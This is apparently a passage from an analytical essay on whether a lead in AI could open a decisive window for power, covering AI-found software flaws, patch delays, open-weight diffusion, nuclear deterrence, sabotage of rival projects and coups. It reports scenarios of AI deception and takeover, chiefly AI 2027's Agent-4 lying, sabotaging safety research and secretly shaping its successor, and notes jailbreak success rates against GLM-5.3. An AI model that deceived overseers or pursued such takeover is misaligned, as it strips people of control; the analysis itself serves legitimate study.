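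VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while maintainers have released fixes for 629. He adds that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

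Companies do seem to fix flaws much faster in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Maintainers of open-source software also have to deal with bad reports. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Careful checking makes each report more useful, but it takes time.

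VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and sees this as a reason to doubt the danger. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The head start probably raised the bar more for large companies' own products than for the open-source software inside them.

### The time before a fix reaches users

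Repairing a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. Users are safe only once they install the repair, and that usually takes longer. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch flaws that attackers were already known to use rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Defenders were already falling behind before strong cyber models such as Mythos Preview arrived.

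Publishing a security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Such work used to require scarce experts, as Anthropic notes in a study of the same problem. Slow updates are therefore more dangerous than they were a few years ago.

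### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models have arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

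Anthropic employees wrote that assessment, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI. An independent measure is less alarming. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 may be dangerous without being quite as good as Mythos Preview.

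AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between frontier and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for models released before GLM-5.3. Its simulated company networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show how well the models would do against an actively defended network.

Writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, which adds up to 57 days, although the two figures come from different sets of flaws. An organisation that starts at once can therefore finish well within four months. Many don't, and when a flaw is in open-source software, organisations have to wait for somebody else to fix it.

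### When defenders' AI is too far behind

How much protection widely used AI provides depends on how far ahead the attacker's AI is at the time of the attack. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the earlier check, with one of the best models then available, had apparently missed most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

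In a late acceleration, the same delay would leave defenders much further behind. In the previous section's sharp example, where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, a four-month lag becomes a 58-fold gap. Defenders might then miss whole kinds of attack.

People and institutions would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

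Updating software would also be too slow. In the sharp example, the leader's AI becomes about 17 times as capable in the last 57 days before progress stops. A critic of open-weight models quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Spying and leaks might not keep pace with research either, as Kokotajlo argued in 2019. In the discussion of his later review, he said this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh shrinking time leads.

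Some defences don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Defenders can use an older model to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors, removing those flaws before anyone exploits them. Limiting who can log in to a system, or keeping it off the internet, also helps against attacks that nobody has thought of. The same article in The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

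Defenders could also save time by letting AI install patches without human approval. But an AI that can change everyone's software at once is an attractive target, and it is dangerous if it has aims of its own.

### How diffusion can lower the bar

An attacker can do more damage by hacking a factory run by AI than by hacking one where people operate the machines by hand. As companies and governments automate more of their work, a more capable AI has more systems to take over. Automation could make a country richer and better armed but easier to paralyse.

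Many of these systems share the same weaknesses. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate the website of a bank or email provider. The maintainers have since fixed it. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Shared software also helps defenders, since one fix can protect everyone who installs it, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw that defenders have missed.

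AI models can share the same weaknesses too. If thousands of companies use the same model to watch for intruders, an attacker who learns to deceive it could go undetected at all of them. Using several models would help, though less if their developers had trained them on one another's answers.

AI systems already in wide use could also serve as the forces in an AI takeover. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to join together against the people in charge. He compares this to a coup, in which the plotters don't have to defeat the army if enough of it is on their side. Wide use of AI would help the plotters if many systems shared the same hidden aims, but hinder them if some systems were loyal and could expose the rest.

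The leading developer could also switch off the models its customers use. A government or bank whose defences depended on a hosted model could then lose those defences when it most needed them. Access can end quickly even without an attack, as it did in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models.

But a sudden withdrawal would alert everyone that something was wrong. Customers could also switch to the next-best developer, although this would help them less if the withdrawal came late in a sharp acceleration.

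### Renting a model, owning it and running it

How much the spread of AI protects a country depends on what kind of access the country has. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can copy the model and run it, but running many copies takes a lot of chips.

| What the user has | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a provider | The best model on sale, without needing to own chips | The provider can monitor, change or withdraw the model |
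| The model's weights | Permanent, private use that nobody can switch off | The model gets older, and running it takes chips |
| Enough chips | Many AI workers at once | The chips are only as useful as the models available to run on them |

AISI notes that open-weight models are dependable because a provider can't change them or take them away. For the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous one. A developer that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and ban attackers, but it can also cut off defenders.

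Some kinds of defence need only a model's weights and a modest amount of computing power. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a 32-step simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small organisation could afford to test its own network this way.

Defending a whole country would take far more chips. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In an emergency, a country without its own chips would have to compete for them with everyone else who suddenly needed protection.

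AI that runs on cheap hardware may still be far behind the leader's. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within about a year. If capability doubles every six months, AI that is a year behind is a quarter as capable as the leader's. At the end of the sharp example, the leader's AI would be more than 400 times as capable as AI a year behind it.

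### A rising bar and an accelerating leader

Whether diffusion prevents a decisive window depends on how fast the bar rises compared with the leader's AI. Suppose that overcoming today's world takes AI 16 times as capable as the leader has now, which is four doublings. The leader improves as in the sharp example: its first doubling takes six months, each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and progress stops after ten. It gets there after 19.4 months. Meanwhile, diffusion moves the bar at a steady rate of r doublings a month:

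- Leader's level after t months = ln(1 − t/20) / ln 0.7, until it reaches 10
- Bar after t months = 4 + rt

The window opens when the leader's level passes the bar. If the bar keeps rising, the window closes after 6/r months, when the bar reaches ten doublings.

| Movement of the bar | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls one doubling every 10 months | Month 12.5 | Never | No end |
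| Stays where it is | Month 15.2 | Never | No end |
| Rises one doubling every 10 months | Month 17.4 | Month 60 | 43 months |
| Rises one doubling every 5 months | Month 18.7 | Month 30 | 11 months |
| Rises one doubling every 3⅓ months | Month 19.4 | Month 20 | About 18 days |
| Rises one doubling every 3 months | Never | Never | None |

Slow diffusion delays the window by only two months, because the leader is improving so fast by then. Faster diffusion mainly shortens the window. It removes the window completely only if the bar doubles about every 3.2 months, nearly twice as fast as the leader's first doubling.

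Without the acceleration, much slower diffusion would be enough to keep the bar out of the leader's reach. If the leader's AI kept doubling in capability every six months, it would never reach a bar that doubled every five months. With the acceleration, the leader passes that same bar in month 19. Years of steady progress without a window are therefore little evidence that one will not open later.

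The ceiling on progress also matters. If the leader could keep doubling without limit, each time faster than before, a steadily rising bar could delay the window's opening but not prevent it. In this example, the delay would be less than five months.

The longest windows in the table are probably too long, because the steady rise represents slow adaptation by society as a whole. A rival three months behind the leader would complete its tenth doubling three months after the leader did. If it could use its AI for defence straight away, it might close the window years before society caught up. A rival that only rented the leader's AI might not be able to close the window, since the leader could cut it off.

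Nobody has measured how fast the real bar is moving, and the example uses a single number for it when each kind of defence has its own. In cybersecurity, the bar seems to be rising for companies that use strong AI to repair their own code. It may be falling for organisations that take months to install updates, since attackers' tools are improving faster than their defences. A leader could look for a way in through these slower organisations, especially if the better-defended companies depend on them for electricity, water or software.

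## Whether better AI would give power over rivals in time

Even an AI that could overcome a rival's defences would have to do so before the rival caught up. In the sharp acceleration described earlier, its owner would have about six weeks to a year, depending on the size of the owner's lead. Armies and factories rarely change that fast, so the owner would have to rely mostly on software and on equipment it already had.

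### From a model to a weapon

Intelligence analysis could improve almost at once. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A better model could start on this backlog as soon as it had access. It could also plan operations, write persuasive messages, find flaws in software and design weapons.

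Turning a design into a working weapon takes much more work, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If AI had a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to set up factories, organise production and teach soldiers to use the drones. That takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise expects many of AI's advantages to take years to materialise, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce goods.

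According to ScienceBlog, a RAND study of AI and future warfare found that a large swarm of cheap drones can beat a smaller force of better ones. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Software that makes every drone four times as effective is therefore worth only as much as doubling the number of drones. A leader could quickly update its existing drones with such software, but it would still lose to a rival with three times as many.

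Research could even advance so fast that the leader's own new weapons would be obsolete by the time they left the factory. A paper by OpenAI considers a scenario in which military science advances by a century every decade. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, science would be fifty years beyond the level expected by the time that submarine retired.

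The table gives rough guesses at how long different uses of AI would take to affect a rival. Capable robots could speed up the last two.

| Use of AI | What it needs besides software | Time before it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence and planning | Data, and leaders who trust the results | Weeks |
| Cyber operations | Access to the rival's systems | Weeks to months |
| Persuasion | Time for officials, soldiers or voters to change their minds | Months |
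| Better software for existing weapons | Testing and training | Months to a year |
| New weapons in large numbers | Prototypes, factories, supplies and training | More than a year |
| National missile defence or a new satellite network | Thousands of machines, many of them in space | Several years |

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon doubts that AI will change this. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, and its economy is about a thousandth the size of the American and South Korean economies combined, yet neither country can safely invade it. Even the hundredfold economic lead in the RAND simulations would not by itself let the leading state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

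Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival.

To escape this, a leader would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani lists three ways to do it: destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike, disabling the command networks that would order retaliation, or shooting down any missiles that survive.

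A first strike would have to work against nearly every weapon at once. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be catastrophic. The table illustrates this for a hypothetical rival with 100 hidden launchers, assuming the attacker's success against each is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
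|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

Real failures would not be independent, since one good decoy might save many launchers at once. Even in the last row, there is a one-in-20 chance of nuclear retaliation.

Even a first strike that was certain to destroy 95% of a rival's nuclear weapons would be dangerous, because 15 out of 300 warheads would survive. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) concludes that most leaders would not attempt a first strike without complete certainty, and that AI cannot provide it.

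The attacker could not learn its real chances by practising. A rehearsal against the rival's actual forces or networks might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the rival's best-kept secrets. Fearon adds that there are no past cases to check an AI's forecast against. Some things would also be unpredictable in practice, such as which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private.

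Retaliation may not depend on leaders surviving. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union had a system meant to retaliate automatically if the national command appeared to have been destroyed.

Some strategists think an imperfect first strike would still be valuable. Under the "damage limitation" approach, which has long been American policy, losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. AI that could destroy most of a rival's weapons might therefore make the leading country's threats more believable. Better technology could change how many cities a country expects to lose, but Winter-Levy notes that how much damage it would accept is a political question.

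### How AI might weaken deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by doing most of the design and engineering, which could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

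Judging by his own figures, this would be hard. At the two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because most of the cost of many parts comes from designing and testing them. But even a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor's cost down to that of the missile.

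A much richer leader might accept that price, but it would still need time. Pimpale imagines networks of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of one such network in 2028. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Projects this large would take longer than a one-year window, and rivals would have advance warning of them.

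A sudden improvement in analysis would be much harder to notice. If the leader's AI learned to find mobile launchers in images that satellites were already taking, there would be no new hardware for rivals to see. Rivals could protect themselves with decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI. But they might not know they needed more of these until it was too late.

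Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. This advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it shows that concealment can fail for a while before the side relying on it adapts.

Winter-Levy cites research concluding that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. At ten times the normal pace, 20 years of research would take two years, though building and placing sensors throughout the oceans would not speed up as much. He considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. Such attacks might delay retaliation rather than prevent it, because the command systems have many backups.

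There is strong evidence that a leader could not build a new national missile defence within a year, but weaker evidence that much better AI could not find a rival's weapons with existing sensors. Nobody has seen such an AI, and governments keep the relevant data secret. Goldstein and Salib remain unsure for similar reasons in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), and warn against both underrating AI and assuming it could do anything. Even if the AI could find every weapon, its owner would have no safe way to confirm that it had.

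### When a rival sees the window coming

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a competitor dominate them. They propose turning these threats into a stable form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

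Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. Their main red line is AI that develops its successors without human help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents for sabotaging a rival's project, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

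A rival four months behind could catch up by sabotaging the leader's project enough to delay it by four months, provided that the leader did not sabotage the rival in return. The rival would not have to destroy the project, and it would have to do less damage if the lead were shorter.

However, the rival has to see how close the leader is to know when to act. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see chips bought for a public cloud service, think they are meant for building superintelligence, and attack without cause.

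MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also criticise the lack of clear red lines that anyone could monitor. METR's experience in 2026 supports this criticism, since it could not say precisely how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside whether AI was doing most of a company's research or all of it.

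Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because automated research, unlike a failed power grid, is not obvious to everyone.

Critics also doubt that the threats are credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and that blocking the supply of advanced chips could delay a project for months or years. Iran has already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so attacks on data centres are possible in a war.

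Rivals might have the least time for sabotage when it would matter most. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the move from automated research to superintelligence to take months to years, which would give rivals time to respond. But slow takeoffs are the least likely to produce a decisive lead. In a sharp takeoff, rivals might have only a few months to notice the acceleration, agree on what it meant and act.

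Mazarr thinks the problem is less acute because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and will be better at some things than others, so no single moment would offer complete dominance. This describes the gradual phase well, but a late acceleration could compress most of those steps into a few months. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make their own societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and attributes much of the danger to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

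That expectation could cause a war even if it were wrong. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened governments might let more people launch nuclear weapons, or build systems that launch them automatically. Both would make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. Better security at AI companies could also backfire. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, rivals would have only missile attacks left to threaten.

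In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. A leader hoping to exploit a short window would have good reason to keep the race closed.

The leader might also strike first, because a country with a few months' advantage would know that its position was about to get worse. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be started to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one.

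### Control without a war between great powers

A leader might get much of what it wanted without attacking a nuclear-armed rival. It could threaten to withhold its AI from countries that depended on it, or offer them cheap access in return for concessions. Such pressure would work best on small countries without nuclear weapons or another supplier. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear powers as "extremely mixed". Sanctions also take time to do damage, so a government that expected the leader's advantage to end within months could wait.

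Better AI could also give a country an advantage in regional conflicts. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when a country's vital interests are at stake. If China had much better AI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country ahead in AI could therefore gain a great deal of influence without ruling the world. It would still need ships, drones and soldiers, so a lead of a few weeks would mainly help it plan and make better use of the forces it already had.

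Bargaining from strength could be quicker. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never used its weapons. But rivals would give way only if they believed it could disarm them, and showing them evidence would help them defend themselves. For instance, if it proved it could find hidden launchers, its rivals would have a reason to hide them differently. An agreement signed under such pressure might also collapse when the pressure ended, unless it had changed something hard to reverse, such as who held the AI chips.

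Capturing a government from within avoids many of these problems. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state, military officer or AI company leader seizes power with AI systems loyal to one person. Some of these systems might hide their loyalty or control armies of robots and drones. The AI itself might also seize power, as Kokotajlo feared.

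Nuclear deterrence does little to stop a coup, because a government cannot threaten to bomb its own capital. Plotters could prepare during the gradual phase, as the government and armed forces came to rely on AI. Once the AI was in place, they might need only a few weeks to seize power.

A successful coup would give the winner control of one country, but all of that country's foreign rivals would still be armed. If the country were the United States, the winner would control a nuclear arsenal and the largest share of the world's AI chips, but would face the same deterrence from Russia and China as any other American government.

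### What a short window could be used for

A window of weeks suits actions that need no new equipment and whose results outlast the advantage. A coup is the clearest example, since whoever controls the police, army and courts can keep power without having the best AI. Sabotaging competitors' AI projects is another example. In a window of several months, a leader could also negotiate agreements, pressure dependent countries and improve the software in its existing weapons.

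The leader in AI would probably need an advantage lasting years to conquer a nuclear-armed state, make itself safe from that state's missiles, replace whole armies with new machines, or outgrow the rest of the world economically. Ruling a hostile population would also require continuing superiority, because resistance could outlast the window.

The leader's most promising use of a short window might therefore be to lengthen it. If it could slow its competitors' AI research by two years without starting a war, it would have time to build hardware that takes more than a few months to build. It might be able to do this to other companies in the same country with the government's help. Doing it to a nuclear-armed state would be the kind of attack that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to threaten, and the target could respond while its missiles still worked.

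## What a leader would need in order to act

To use a window for decisive action, a leader would have to know that it is open, have an AI it can trust with the task, have the authority to act, and decide within weeks. It would also have to choose an action whose effect outlasts its lead. A leader that didn't meet all of these requirements might let the opportunity pass, as the United States may have done in the late 1940s.

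### Recognising the window

A leading developer knows how good its own models are, but it also needs to know how good its rivals' unreleased models are and how well the rest of the world could defend itself. METR took eleven weeks to judge how much Anthropic's research had sped up, even with the company's help. In the sharp acceleration described earlier, a developer two months ahead is at least eight times as capable as its follower for only six weeks, which is less time than METR's assessment took.

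The leader would also have to guess how long to wait, because nobody in the company would know in advance when its progress would stop. In that example, the six weeks begin about two weeks before that point and end about four weeks after it. The leader would give up some of its advantage by acting too early and lose all of it by waiting too long.

### The newest AI is the least tested

Only the newest AI gives the leader a large advantage, and nobody has had much time to test it. The leader can test a model for months before relying on it for anything dangerous, but by then its rivals may have one just as good.

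*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen with Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, describes this problem. In the scenario, Agent-3, an AI system built by a fictional American company called OpenBrain, works so fast that people need several days to double-check what it does in one. If checking each day's work took three days, and OpenBrain stopped all other work in the meantime, 20 days of Agent-3's work would take two months to check and use up a two-month lead. OpenBrain uses an older model to help with the checking, but that model is less capable than Agent-3.

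More testing might not show whether an AI has the right goals. When OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be honest, it is caught lying less often, which could mean that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. Its good behaviour in tests could likewise mean that it has the right goals, or that it is hiding the wrong ones until it can safely act on them.

The table shows what the leader would lose by pausing to check in the sharp example, assuming the pause comes before the window opens. During the pause, the leader is assumed to stop improving its AI while its follower carries on.

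| Lead before the pause | Window with no pause | With a two-week pause | With a one-month pause | With a two-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | None | None |
| 4 months | 4.4 months | 3.7 months | 2.9 months | 6 weeks |
| 8 months | 10.5 months | 9.8 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |

Each month the leader spends checking shortens the window by about a month and a half, because the follower gets a month closer and the leader then needs about two weeks longer to get eight times ahead. A country eight months ahead would still have time to act after a month of checking, but a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor would not.

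Checking the AI after progress had stopped would delay the leader only for as long as the checks took. But the AI would then be at its most capable, and earlier versions would have helped design it. If any of those versions had hidden aims, it might already have passed them on.

### How *AI 2027* spends the lead

In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has most of China's 10% and is two months behind, having started from a stolen OpenBrain model. AI makes research 25 times as fast at OpenBrain and 10 times as fast at DeepCent. In September, OpenBrain's new Agent-4 begins to make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead becomes worth more than eight years of ordinary progress.

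OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage it. Tools that look for dangerous thoughts keep raising alarms, but they often raise false ones. The staff want to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead.

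In *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two members would have to switch sides to change the decision.

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, OpenBrain is three months ahead, and China offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. The President refuses because America is winning. But OpenBrain's lead gives power to its AI. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, and by the end of December people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control.

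The AI doesn't kill people on a large scale until 2030. By then it has spent two years building factories and robots, and the American and Chinese AIs have arranged a sham peace deal that merges them into a single successor. Lifland told AXRP that an AI in this position would have little reason to hurry, because it would be confident that people would not take back control. It would also want to be sure it could survive without them. OpenBrain's lead of a few months only has to last until people depend on Agent-5, which can then build up its physical power without rushing.

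In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, forcing them to send one another messages in English. It brings in several dozen outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

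OpenBrain recovers because the government makes other American companies sell it most of their chips. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power to 50%, five times China's share. By February 2028, AI makes research 200 times as fast at OpenBrain and 150 times as fast at DeepCent. OpenBrain uses up its time lead on safety work and gains a new one from the extra chips. It could not have done this without the government's help.

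Even the better ending depends on luck. Lifland said the writers tried for a while to produce one with a longer slowdown but could not make the international politics believable, so they had to assume that a few months would be enough to make the AI safe. They do not recommend either ending as a plan.

Lifland now expects a closer race between companies than *AI 2027* depicts. Early in that scenario, the other American developers are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. A later story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind. In the sharp example, a one-month lead makes the leader at most about seven times as capable as its follower, so no window would open if decisive action required being eight times as capable.

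A closer race would make it harder for one company to take control, but would leave each company less time to check its AI. The race also might not stay close. Lifland thinks the leader could buy chips from competitors, who would get less value from them because their AI was weaker. He also thinks that a company the government favoured could probably crush its competitors, even if their AI were almost as good.

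### The dispute over acting alone

A leader worried about safety might want to use its window for a pivotal act, which would permanently end the danger from other AI projects. In an essay quoted in Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that somebody has to do something like this, because if a careful developer built safe AI and stopped there, a less careful one might destroy the world six months or a year later. His example of a sufficient act is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

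He also argues that any AI strong enough to stop every other project would itself be dangerous. If he is right, the leader can't avoid the testing problem by using an older, safer model for the job.

Critch agrees that an institution would need dangerous AI to do this alone, and he takes that as a reason not to plan on acting alone. A laboratory that intended to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its competitors, who might race harder to carry out a drastic plan of their own first. The laboratory would also need staff who were willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

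He prefers a pivotal process shared among many states and companies. This is harder to coordinate, but it can happen piece by piece and causes less alarm. He claims that it is safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone, but not that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control Critch's worldwide network for disabling rogue AI, and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. Another reader asked whether a false alarm would lead the network to attack a computer in China or Russia. Software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI might also be complex enough for that AI to hack.

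These are serious problems for Critch's example, but burning all GPUs raises most of them too. Somebody would have to choose the targets, and some countries would resist. States that built a network together would at least have to settle such questions beforehand, while a laboratory could act alone without telling anyone else first.

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger defends the idea of pivotal acts in the comments on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. He thinks AI will destroy the world by default and that only some major, deliberate action can prevent this. His critic compares AI to a nuclear power station. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, he says, but engineers make reactors safe with many layers of protection. The critic expects developers to work on safety partly because safer AI is more useful, though he doesn't think this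 will be enough.

Bensinger answers that because AI is new, general lessons about complex systems can't show whether it is an exception. That is fair, but it doesn't show that AI is an exception. Much depends on speed. During years of gradual progress, institutions could add layers of protection and repair the ones that failed. If the dangerous period lasted only a few months, they would have to rely on whatever they had already built.

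A leader that used its window only to delay its rivals would also need a plan for the time it gained. Commenting on a post that criticizes people for calling any delay of a few years a pivotal act, Bensinger says that a delay can count, but only with a plan for using it. For instance, a six-year delay would be enough if making AI safe took six more years.

A six-week window would be much too short to design, negotiate and build a worldwide safety system. States would have to do nearly all of this during the gradual phase, leaving only the decision to switch the system on. The American government in *AI 2027* prepares early, but mostly for acting alone. By August 2027, officials have plans to seize competitors' data centres, attack Chinese ones and shut down American ones in an emergency. They also discuss an arms control treaty, but prefer ways to increase America's lead. When the committee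 meets in October, an "eleventh-hour treaty" seems too unlikely to consider seriously.

### What governments allow

A company's leaders might agree on a plan but lack the government's permission to carry it out. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

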